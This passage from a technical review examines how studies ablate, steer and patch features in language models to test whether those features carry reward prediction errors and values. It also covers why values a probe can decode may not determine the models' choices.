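The two-step task allows a more demanding prediction. Suppose the researcher adds 1 to the error after Llama has gone left, seen an apple and gone right, and that Llama takes this same route in every later episode. If right is the better action at the apple, an ordinary TD learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would show these shifts:

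| Later episodes | Log-odds of right at the apple | Log-odds of left at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.03 |
| 5 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| 20 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The effect on the opening move is delayed because the higher value at the apple enters the prediction error for going left gradually, one episode at a time. A learner that credited every move in an episode with the points at the end would change both choices at once.

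Researchers cannot use these shifts to tell an error from a reward, because δ = r − Q, so adding 1 to either changes the value by the same amount. They can tell the two apart by setting the signal to zero. In the three-trial example, with a learning rate of 0.5, the value was 0.5 before the second outcome, which had a reward of zero. Setting the error to zero keeps the value at 0.5. Setting the reward to zero changes nothing, since it was already zero, and the value still falls to 0.25.

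### Zeroing one feature in the two-step task

Before each choice in the two-step task, Demircan and colleagues set the autoencoder feature that best matched the TD error to zero and replaced the output of block 34 with the resulting reconstruction. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices became less probable under the Q-learning model. As a control, they zeroed the feature in the same block that had the lowest correlation with the TD error, and this did not make the choices less probable under the Q-learning model.

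Llama evidently depended on something in the feature. But at most a few dozen of the 16,384 features varied in any block, so each one may account for a large part of what changes in the activations during a game. Removing one of them is a much bigger intervention than it would be if all 16,384 varied.

The worse fit to Q-learning is also ambiguous, because a player who makes more random choices fits almost any learning model worse. Demircan and colleagues report only how probable the choices were, but fitting α and β to the games with the lesion would be easy and could help show whether the lesion weakened the error signal or added noise to the choices. Multiplying every error by some factor has the same effect on the learner as multiplying α by that factor, so a weaker error signal should look like a lower learning rate with β unchanged, while noise should look like a lower β. The two can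 be hard to separate in a short game, because the log-odds at first depend mainly on the product of α and β.

The effect of zeroing this feature is also unclear, because prediction errors can be negative but SAE feature activations cannot. If the feature is active only after positive errors, zeroing it removes the signal for those errors and leaves the signal for negative ones in place. If it has a resting level and drops after negative errors, zeroing it imitates a large negative error before every choice. Replacing the feature with its average activation would avoid the second problem.

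Demircan and colleagues also multiplied the feature by −10. In later blocks, the best correlations with Q-values and TD errors then fell substantially. If the feature were the error in a learner with α at 0.1, this intervention would have a dramatic effect on behaviour. The update would become

Q ← Q − (r − Q) = 2Q − r

The value of a route that gives 9 points each time would go from 0 to −9, then −27, then −63, so Llama would learn to avoid the best route it had found. Such a reversal would be much stronger evidence than poor play. The paper reports that the correlations fell, but it does not report a reversal.

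The correlations may have fallen simply because steering pushed the activations out of their normal range. The autoencoder never produces a feature at −10 times its usual level. If the researchers used later autoencoders trained on undisturbed activations, those autoencoders would probably describe the altered activations badly, and correlations with many quantities would fall.

### The control and the reconstruction

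The method of zeroing a feature introduces a second change. Write x for the original activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and fᵢDᵢ for the feature's contribution to it. The intervention replaces x with x̂ − fᵢDᵢ, so the total change is

(x̂ − x) − fᵢDᵢ

The term fᵢDᵢ is the intended ablation, and x̂ − x is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. This error disturbs the network even when the researcher changes no feature.

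The control lesion contains the same reconstruction error, so this error cannot explain why zeroing the TD feature hurt the fit and zeroing the control feature did not. However, Demircan and colleagues compare Llama's points under the TD lesion only with its points in games without a lesion. Unless those games also used reconstructions, part of the drop in points could come from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Subtracting fᵢDᵢ directly from x would avoid this problem.

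Using the least-correlated feature as a control is a weaker part of the design. A feature that is nearly always off could be selected because it correlates with almost nothing, but setting it to zero would have little effect. A better control would be about as active as the TD feature and contribute about as much to the activation, but track something else, such as the number of episodes played. A feature that tracks the latest points would be especially useful, because it would test whether the error matters beyond the reward.

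### The grid and the graph

In the 5 by 5 grid, Demircan and colleagues zeroed four features at once, each in a different block, to get a stronger effect. Llama became significantly worse at predicting the agents' moves. Zeroing the least-correlated features in the same blocks made very little difference. Zeroing the original four also reduced correlations with the agents' Q-values and TD errors.

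In the behavioural tests on the same grid, removing all the rewards from the prompt lowered Llama's accuracy by at most a few percentage points. If the four features carry only what Llama learns from rewards, zeroing them should lower accuracy by a similarly small amount. A much larger drop would suggest that they also carry something else, such as the agents' earlier moves. The paper does not compare the two drops.

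In the graph task, the researchers zeroed the feature in block 64 that correlated most strongly with the TD error of the successor representation. Llama's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Guessing among the 15 words would give 6.7 per cent, so zeroing the feature removed about 30 per cent of Llama's advantage over guessing. In block 65, the arrangement of the nodes no longer showed the three communities clearly, and later features matched the successor representation less well.

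This is a large effect for one feature, but Demircan and colleagues describe no control lesion for the graph task, so the reconstruction could account for some of it. The behavioural measure also isn't specific to the successor representation, since a model can do well by knowing only each word's neighbours. A lesion that removed only Llama's knowledge of the wider graph should have left its next-word predictions mostly intact.

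### Exploration in Little Alchemy 2

Pan and colleagues zeroed the features in Llama 3.1 70B that best matched empowerment and uncertainty. Zeroing the empowerment feature reduced empowerment's weight in the regression that predicts Llama's choices. This is more specific evidence than a lower score would be, because the regression measures the strategy that the feature should support. But the weight was already near zero before the ablation, and Pan and colleagues don't describe a control feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the empowerment feature hardly changed the regression.

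Zeroing the empowerment feature in layer 72 of the larger model changed which elements Llama chose. This also counts against their suggestion that Llama settles on a choice in its first layers.

Zeroing the uncertainty feature in layer 2 did far more damage. Most trials became invalid because Llama named elements it did not have, and too few valid trials remained for a regression. The ablation seems to have disrupted Llama's ability to follow the game itself. If Llama had only lost track of which elements were untried, it would still have picked from the available ones, perhaps repeating a few. In layer 2, the feature may well carry information about the words in the prompt.

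The smaller Llama gives better evidence about uncertainty, because zeroing the matching feature in layer 7 left enough valid trials for a regression. The regression weight on uncertainty dropped substantially. Performance also dropped markedly, so the effect was not confined to one strategy.

Pan and colleagues then tried to improve Llama's play by strengthening the features, and also tested weakening them. Even small changes to the uncertainty feature did severe damage. Llama made about as many discoveries as it originally had when the empowerment feature was at 1.5 times its normal activation, and fewer at the other settings.

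Losses in both directions could come from general damage or from changing a real learning signal. Doubling or halving every prediction error doubles or halves the effective learning rate, and a learner whose rate suits the task would do worse either way. For empowerment, it would be more useful to measure whether strengthening the feature raised the weight of empowerment in Llama's choices, even if Llama discovered fewer elements. The settings for the uncertainty feature included a factor of 1, which should leave the feature unchanged and so show how much the reconstruction itself harms performance, but the paper does not discuss that result.

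### Zeroing the value coordinates

Xu and colleagues studied the version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained further by reinforcement learning, which solved 75.2 per cent of the maths problems in MATH500 when intact. They set the 1 per cent of residual-stream coordinates with the largest weights in their value probe to zero in a single layer, then tested the network on the same problems.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
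|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value probe | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Random | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Next-token probe | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Largest weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Wanda | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |

The entries are percentages of problems solved. Wanda is a pruning method that combines the size of each weight with the size of the activations it multiplies.

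The value coordinates clearly matter a great deal to this network, but perhaps not because they carry an estimate of success. A network that had lost such an estimate might continue with bad approaches for too long or fail to detect mistakes, but it should still solve easy problems. The accuracy of 1.2 per cent after the lesion in layer 5 suggests that the lesion disrupted something more basic.

To test whether the effect was specific, Xu and colleagues repeated the layer 2 lesion on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on ARC. It changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on PopQA and falling from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on EntityQuestions. The lesion therefore did not simply destroy the network's ability to read a question and write an answer.

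Answer length may explain much of the contrast. A worked solution to a maths problem can run to hundreds of tokens, whereas the answer to a factual question is often just a name. Suppose the lesion adds a 0.2 per cent chance, at each token, of a mistake that makes the answer wrong. An answer of 10 tokens would avoid such a mistake 98 per cent of the time, but one of 300 tokens would avoid it only 55 per cent of the time. Testing a factual task with long answers, or a reasoning task with very short ones, would show whether length or the type of task is responsible. The lesion in layer 2 also damaged maths the least, so testing factual recall after the lesion in layer 5 would be a harder test.

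Alternatively, the probe may have selected coordinates with unusually large activations. Zeroing these deletes their information but also changes every other coordinate, because a transformer like Qwen rescales the vector by its overall size before each part of a block. If 3,583 coordinates have a size of 1 and one has a size of 50, the root-mean-square size of the vector is about 1.3. Zeroing the large coordinate reduces this to about 1, so every other coordinate is about 30 per cent larger after rescaling than it would have been. Zeroing a random coordinate has almost no such effect.

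Xu and colleagues also tested several methods of selecting unusual coordinates or weights in layer 2. Zeroing "massive activations" left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0 per cent, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between activations, reduced it to 65.8 per cent, about a quarter of the effect of zeroing the value coordinates. Removing the value coordinates therefore does more damage than removing other unusual ones, but the comparisons do not measure how far the sets overlap. A direct test would replace each value coordinate with its average, which removes its variation but keeps its typical size.

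They also looked for a link between value and prediction errors. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, they zeroed the top 20 per cent of value coordinates in earlier layers and plotted the activation of one of their "dopamine neurons" in layer 5. The peaks and troughs of the curve moved, whereas zeroing a random 20 per cent of coordinates left it much the same. The plot shows only one coordinate, and 20 per cent is a very large lesion given the effect of zeroing 1 per cent in the smaller model.

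Xu and colleagues have made the paper's wording more cautious. In an earlier version, they described their plots as "revealing the existence of dopamine neurons within LLMs". In the current version, they write in the heading of the intervention section that value neurons "might be" related to reward, and they call the experiments preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence, although they still write in the abstract that the paper provides causal evidence. They list as open problems the stability of the selected coordinates and their possible overlap with large activations. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they do not describe its findings.

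### Random directions and changes of dose

One way to distinguish a specific effect from general damage is to disturb the network equally strongly in an unrelated direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control. The study found a direction in the activations of Qwen 3.5-2B that separates English from Chinese, and added it to the residual stream during English prompts. Adding it at layer 18 made 99.4 per cent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random direction of the same length.

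The outcome in this study is also well chosen, because general damage to a network can easily lower its score in a game but should not make it write fluent Chinese. A bandit experiment can have an equally specific outcome if the researcher measures the log-odds of a particular arm.

However, random directions are a fairly weak control. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, adding a random vector of length 1 typically moves the activation by only about 0.02 along any other given direction. If the network relies on a modest number of directions, most of a random disturbance falls along directions that have little effect. Comparing the prediction-error feature with other active features would be a stricter test. Even the random control was less clean in Llama-3.2-1B, where random directions partly changed the output language in late layers.

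Srivastav also varied the steering strength from zero to 30 times the average distance between the two languages. In Qwen's last layer, steering produced Chinese, but the text was often repetitive, so measuring only the share of Chinese characters would have made a partial breakdown look like good control. The dose-response test is stricter for a prediction error, because the formula αβΔ gives the slope. Small positive and negative changes should move the log-odds in opposite directions and in proportion to Δ. Damage would be more likely to pull the probabilities towards 50 per cent, whatever the sign of the change.

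### Patching between matched histories

Adding a large number to a feature can create activations that never occur in normal play. Patching partly avoids this by taking the new activation from another real game. The two games should have the same length and the same latest outcome, so that the patch does not bring in a different reward.

Take an arm that has paid 1, 0 and 1 in one game and 0, 0 and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the last error is 0.75 in the first game and 1 in the second. The arm's final value is 0.625 in the first game and 0.5 in the second. A researcher copies one feature from the second game into the first, at the last outcome. The result depends on what the feature carries:

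| Content of the feature | Value in the first game after the patch |
|---|---|
| Last reward | 0.625, unchanged |
| Prediction error | 0.75 |
| Updated value | 0.5 |

A prediction error and a value would thus move the choice in opposite directions. The error raises the value because the last trial of the first game started with a higher expectation, 0.25 instead of 0, and half of a larger error is now added to it.

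Patching can still give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching part of an activation can make a network behave as if a feature had changed, even though the network does not normally use that part to produce the behaviour. The patch does this by activating a dormant pathway.

Patching a single direction can change a network's choice even when the network doesn't use the prediction error. Suppose an activation varies along a direction u, which carries the prediction error but has no effect on the output. The network would respond to changes along a perpendicular direction v, but the activation doesn't vary along v in normal games. A researcher patches the direction halfway between them, (u + v)/√2. If the two games differ by 4 along u, the patch adds 2 along u and 2 along v. The movement along v changes the choice,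 and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses the prediction error. Copying the whole activation would have moved it by 4 along u and 0 along v, leaving the choice unchanged.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, therefore compare the effect of patching part of an activation against a reference, the effect of patching the whole. They prove that when a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the rest lies along (u − v)/√2, and patching it would move the activation by −2 along v, exactly cancelling the false effect.

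The danger is greatest when a researcher trains the direction to have a large effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the network's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Across fourteen models, the learned effects came close to the effect of replacing the whole input when only the training objective was changed to target that effect. Wu and colleagues dispute that the pathway Makelov and colleagues found in the original illusion is dormant.

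None of the three reward studies trained a direction on its effect, so they avoid the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. However, a feature chosen by correlation can still point partly along a dormant direction.

However, a part's effect can be real even when patching it moves the output further than patching the whole. In the two matched games, patching only the error raises the arm's value by 0.125, and patching only the expectation before the last trial lowers it by 0.25. Patching both lowers it by 0.125, which is the true difference between the games. The error has a real effect, but it is opposite to that of the whole patch because the expectation has a larger effect in the other direction. A researcher therefore needs to patch the expectation as well, and check that the two separate effects add up to the effect of patching both.

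### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the ablated part, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. If removing a feature lowers the log-odds of an action by 0.3 and a later block adds back 0.2, the measured effect is only 0.1. Researchers could measure the direct effect by holding the later blocks at their original activations, except along the path under study.

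In the graph task, correlations with the TD error recovered quickly in later blocks after Demircan and colleagues zeroed the feature in block 64. Those blocks may have computed the error again from earlier words, or other features in block 64 may have carried the same information. Either way, the zeroed feature was not the network's only source of the error signal.

The correlations recovered in later blocks, but Llama's accuracy did not. One explanation is that the network needs the error at block 64 to update its representation of the graph, and the later signal comes too late. Another is that the lesion removed something else that the predictions depended on, and the error decodable in later blocks has little to do with the predictions. Patching only the error signal from an intact run into block 65 would help to decide between these explanations.

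Srivastav's results show a similar gap between steering and ablation. Removing the language direction in Qwen's early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output about the same, at 89 per cent. Removing it in the last layer reduced the share to 17.6 per cent. Later layers can presumably recover the language from the rest of the activation or from earlier tokens, but no layers follow the last one. The model may therefore still be using a feature even if removing it has no effect.

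### The signed test on a single trial

As of December 2026, no study seems to have tested whether changing one prediction error shifts the log-odds of the right action by the right amount and whether that shift then fades at the right rate. Demircan and colleagues came closest when they multiplied their feature by −10, but they intervened before every choice and did not report whether Llama's preferences reversed. Gilg and colleagues steered preferences in both directions, but their tasks involve no learning or prediction errors.

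A researcher can run the network twice on the same prompt, once with the edit and once without, and compare the two arms' probabilities between runs, so the test would not need many games to overcome sampling noise. Even a shift of 0.03 in the log-odds would be visible. To see the effect fade, the researcher can extend both prompts with the same choices and rewards and read the probabilities again after each trial.

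Choosing how much to add is harder, because the researcher first has to estimate how far the feature rises when the fitted error rises by 1, using games that played no part in selecting the feature. The position of the edit also matters. Demircan and colleagues intervened at the word "pick", after the latest outcome, where a change could bias the coming choice without altering any stored value. If the edit were instead made at the token that reports the points, and only in the trial of interest, the coming choice would depend on what later tokens read from that outcome.

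The edit should also affect the action that was just taken. A single-number error signal does not indicate which arm it belongs to, so the network would have to combine it with a record of the last choice. If adding 1 to the signal raises the log-odds of left after a left pull and of right after a right pull, the network is assigning the error to the action that produced it. A feature that favoured the same arm after either pull would be a choice bias, even if it correlated well with the fitted errors.

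## Values that can be decoded but do not govern the choice

A network may choose the worse action even when a probe can accurately decode a value from its activations. *Represented but Not Used* (November 2026) documents this in the most detail. For each decision, it compares the action that a probe ranks highest with the action the model picks. Fitted values raise the same problem, although this study does not take its values from a fitted cognitive model or examine prediction errors.

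### Where the probe ranks actions better than the model

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, three open-weight models that newer ones have surpassed. In the first task, the model had to cross a 5 by 5 grid and reach a goal within 24 steps. It saw only the four neighbouring cells, and the prompt listed which of the cells seen so far were free or blocked. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 12.6 per cent of 1,400 maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 54.6 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B on 58.1 per cent. Failures often involved loops, and Qwen2.5-7B alternated between two actions at least once on 81 per cent of the maps.

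The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The model receives a request, such as a streaming player for under $340, then searches, clicks and buys. Its reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the purchase fits the request. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.51, compared with 0.29 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.25 for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen2.5-32B often browsed until it ran out of steps without buying anything.

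To train a probe, the researchers needed a value for each action. In the grid they used the distance left to travel:

V(s, a) = −d(s′, goal)

Here s′ is the cell that action a leads to, and d is the shortest path on the map seen so far, with unseen cells counted as free. A product's value in the shop is the average reward over 40 runs in which the model clicked on it and continued shopping. The grid probe estimates all four values from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The shop probe predicts which of two products has the higher value from the difference between the activations at their codes in the prompt. Both probes use activations from before the model writes anything.

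The table shows how often the model chose the worse action and how often the probe was right, as percentages calculated from the published results.

| Task and model | Model chose the worse action | Probe right when the model was wrong | Probe right when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 99 | 96 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 36 | 96 | 100 |
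| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 86 | 83 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 45 | 89 | 77 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 50 | 79 | 81 |

The probe did about as well when the model chose badly as when it chose well, so it cannot be decoding only the upcoming choice. The grid results are clearer than the shop results, which partly reflect how the researchers selected the decisions. They kept only pages where the model clicked on at least two different products across repeated samples. The model was therefore already undecided on these pages, and a weak influence of value would be easy to miss.

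### Steering along the probe or along natural differences

The researchers then tried to make the models choose the action that the probe preferred. One method was to push the activation in the direction the probe reads. The other, which they call Natural Value Transport (NVT), starts from pairs of situations that differ in value. In the grid, a pair is the same prompt with one cell marked as free or as blocked. In the shop, it is two products on the same page. For each pair, they recorded the change in value Δv and the change in activation Δh, then fitted a matrix B that predicts the second from the first by minimising

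Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

The weights w balance the pairs, and λ penalises large entries in B. The researchers add Bδv to the activation to raise an action's value by δv.

The direction of a probe, which maps activations to values, can be quite different from that of B, which maps values to activations. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x = v + n and y = n, where v is the difference in value between two actions and n is something unrelated, such as a habit. The best probe is x − y, which equals v. But when v rises and n stays the same, only x changes, so B points along x.

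Now suppose the choice depends on x + y, which equals v + 2n. The n term often outweighs the value v, so the network makes mistakes where the probe does not. Steering along the probe's direction fails because it raises x and lowers y by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged, while steering along x works. This hypothetical network matches the study's main pattern even though it uses value in every choice.

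Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three models. They tested a range of directions given, up to length, by

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two classes, such as true and false answers. Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A moderate λ corrects for that variation and gives a good probe, while a very large λ gives Δμ itself. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as Δμ did, with the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered the models about as well as Δμ did, so the gap depends on the concept.

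In the shop, NVT is closely related to Δμ. With one value difference per pair, the solution is

B = Σ wΔvΔh / (Σ wΔv² + λ)

This is a sum of activation differences that gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in value, so it is unsurprising that NVT often steers better than the probe.

The researchers increased the strength of each edit and measured how fast the log-odds of the preferred action rose. The probe edit had little effect at the scale implied by the probe's readout. At the same length as the NVT edit, it had an effect in some layers, but not consistently across tasks. The NVT edit had a steadier effect in the later layers, and neither random directions nor a shuffled version of B consistently matched it. The comparison at equal length is fairer because the smaller probe edit in the grid is, by construction, the smallest change that moves the readout by the desired amount.

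Next, they used the probe and NVT together during the tasks. At each decision, the probe picked the better action and NVT pushed the model towards it.

| Task and model | Without steering | With steering | Decisions changed | Strength of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 30% | 24% | 12.5 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 64% | 17% | 4 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 68% | 37% | 12.5 |
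| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42% | 8 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 17% | 12.5 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55% | 8 |

The grid rows give success on 100 new maps, and the shop rows give average reward.

### Does Natural Value Transport show that the model uses value?

These results show that the probe's rankings are useful and that the late layers contain directions that change the models' choices. It is less clear that the models use value along those directions without the edit, because B captures anything that changes together with value. In the grid, the model can only discover cells next to it, so marking a newly discovered cell as blocked also makes the move into it illegal. B may therefore contain a signal that the move is not allowed, which would change the choice whether or not the model compares distances. The researchers note that changing the prompt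 may change more than value.

The size of the edits is another reason for doubt. In the grid, an edit of strength 1 corresponds to a difference of one step between two moves. Two legal moves from the same cell differ by at most two steps, because each leads one step closer to the goal or one step further away. The edits for the two Qwen models had a strength of 12.5, more than six times the largest real difference. In the shop, the edits were 8 or 12.5 times the value difference the probe predicted. The penalty λ shrinks B, which explains some of this, but value differences of normal size probably have only a weak effect along these directions.

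The improvement in the grid may also come partly from breaking loops. Qwen2.5-7B looped on 85 per cent of the test maps without steering and on 64 per cent with it. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from repeating the same two moves, and the researchers compared the steered runs only with unsteered ones. Steering with a random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

A more direct test would leave the network unedited and check whether the activation's position along the direction in B predicts the model's choices, including the wrong ones. It should if the model relies on that direction. In the imaginary network, x predicts the choice better than the true value v does, because x also contains some of the habit n.

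### A bandit study in which steering failed

*Can LLMs Understand Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks?*, a Binghamton University research poster by Cohen, Malhotra and Hayes (2025), describes a search for similar signals in a bandit task. They gave Llama 3 8B a game with five coloured buttons, each with its own fixed chance of a reward, and a ready-made history of choices. Some histories were greedy, favouring the button with the best rewards so far, and others were anti-greedy. They took the activations at the chosen colour, reduced them to five numbers per layer, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. It was over 90 per cent accurate in some layers.

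This accuracy may have little to do with value. In a greedy history, one high-reward button usually appears far more often than the others, so a classifier that counted words and rewards might be just as accurate.

The researchers tried to steer Llama with the average difference between greedy and anti-greedy activations. Llama was slightly greedier when they subtracted twice this vector than when they added it, the opposite of what they intended. The vector is a difference in averages, like Δμ, so the use of a probe's weights cannot explain the failure. Perhaps it represented what earlier choices looked like rather than how Llama should choose next.

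Cohen and colleagues also used histories from upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm that scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried arms. Neither the averages nor the bonuses predicted Llama's activations. The researchers looked for associations with individual neurons, so they could have missed a value spread across many neurons. The poster gives few details, so its negative results are best treated as preliminary.

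### Error signals and unused answers

Three studies from 2026 report similar gaps for signals other than value. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to detect when a written solution to a maths problem ends in a wrong answer. On new problems, the probe's AUC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.95. From the solution's first step alone, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. Yet the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

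They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Removing the probe's direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Choosing the best of 12 solutions with the probe gave the 3B model 62 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for a majority vote. Asking the models to revise their answers lowered accuracy by 3 points. Replacing activations in failed solutions with activations from correct ones reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65 to 35 per cent, and blending the two equally reduced it to zero.

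Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Their results show that the signal is hard to exploit, but choosing among finished solutions and asking for revisions don't test whether the model uses it internally. Replacing whole activations inserts content from a different solution, which could make the text incoherent regardless of what the error signal does.

Removing the signal is a better test, but it would raise accuracy only if the signal caused mistakes. If the model used the signal to notice mistakes, removing it should lower accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards high value, for example, it corrected itself less often. One result in the activation-replacement test goes against the conclusion, because subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. However, those percentages suggest a sample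 of about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two answers.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into short chains of mathematical reasoning. A probe on Qwen3-4B decoded the cumulative error count with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers write that the count barely affects the model's confidence, but they describe their evidence as correlational and did not intervene on the count. The probe was already 82 per cent accurate at layer 5, so fairly simple features of the text may provide much of the signal.

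*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a model that gives a wrong answer while the correct one can be decoded from its activations. The prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, followed by filler text that repeats the wrong word. The model must then give the word assigned to the first key. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly only 20 per cent of the time. When it chose a wrong word from the task's list of about 50, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. In a longer version of the task, restating the assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

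### Why a decodable value may not decide the choice

**The network may use a different direction from the probe.** This happens in the network with coordinates x and y. A probe may also combine features the model uses with features it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke down a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for equally large sets that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random sets.

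**The value may appear too late, or at the wrong token.** Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards long-term options. Their probe worked best at layer 26, but adding the probe's direction at that layer at a strength of 20 raised the preference score by only 0.23, compared with 0.55 at layer 19. Gilg and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma. In the filler task, the probe recovered the right word only 8 per cent of the time halfway through the network, so most of the information became readable at the answer position only when few layers were left to use it.

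The choice of which tokens to edit matters because later tokens can attend to all the earlier text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before each move through a grid. Adding a direction associated with a move to the last 12 reasoning tokens produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. But adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice changed its decision in 62.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how confident it had been. Editing activations at a few tokens leaves the rest of the written reasoning in place, and the model can still attend to it.

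**Habit or repetition may outweigh value.** Suppose the log-odds of choosing the better of two arms are βΔQ − κ, where ΔQ is the difference in value and κ is the strength of a habit that favours the worse arm. With β = 3, ΔQ = 0.5 and κ = 2, the log-odds are −0.5, so a model that always takes its most probable action picks the worse arm every time. It still uses the value, because raising ΔQ to 0.7 would reverse its choice. Counting how often a probe and the model disagree cannot distinguish this model from one that ignores value.

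Qwen3-4B shows such a bias. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked it to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model nearly always chose whichever option came first in the prompt. When the options were swapped, it chose the same sum in at most 6 per cent of cases. In the filler task, a bias towards recent words seems to have the same effect. Karim and colleagues patched activations from successful runs and found that late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while late feed-forward layers tended to undo it.

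**The decoded value may be a by-product of something the network computes for another purpose.** In the grid study, a linear probe reconstructed the whole observed map without a mistake in 72 to 80 per cent of states, and another probe estimated every cell's distance to the goal. A probe may be able to rank moves from these activations even if the model never compares them. The feature correlations in Gemma and Qwen would also fit this explanation, since they persisted even where the fitted learners predicted choices less well.

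### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test all four explanations together with a bandit task. They would write pairs of prompts with the same choices and the same last reward, but with the earlier rewards arranged so that the left arm is better in one prompt and the right arm is better in the other. In half of the pairs, the player would have picked one arm many times in a row, and in the other half the choices would be balanced.

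The first step is to compare the log-odds of picking left in the two prompts of a pair, which requires no access to activations. If the log-odds are the same, the model is not using the difference in value. If they differ, the researchers would patch activations from one prompt into the other, one layer and token at a time. They would patch the whole activation, then only the part along the probe's direction, then only the part along the average difference between prompts in other pairs.

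| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The network reads a different direction | At the same layer and token, the average difference shifts the log-odds but the probe's direction does not |
| Value appears too late or at the wrong token | Patching has little effect where the probe works best, but a clear effect at an earlier layer or another token |
| Habit outweighs value | Patching shifts the log-odds after both kinds of history, but changes the most probable choice mainly when the history is balanced |
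| The decoded value is a by-product | Patching everything except the decodable value, at all relevant layers and tokens together, produces the full shift |

More than one explanation may hold, and the by-product test is the hardest to carry out. If the value can be decoded from several directions, the researchers would have to keep removing directions until a newly trained probe could no longer decode it.

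The paired prompts also provide a target for steering. Bhardwaj and colleagues, working on robot models, judge an edit by how closely its effect matches that of actually changing the input. By this standard, an edit that raises the value of left should shift the log-odds as much as the better rewards do. An edit that needs 12.5 times the normal difference in value would fall well short.

### Why failed steering is weak evidence

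Steering can fail even when a network uses the quantity. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the effect of a small edit on the probability of a set of tokens is approximately a product of three factors:

Δ ≈ σ(Ju) × σ(r) × corr(r, Ju)

The vector u is the edit, J converts it into changes in the output scores, and r marks the chosen tokens, such as the name of an arm. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor is small if the output hardly responds to movement along u. In the four models tested, the output's sensitivity was concentrated in about 23 to 47 directions out of thousands, and these directions changed with the context.

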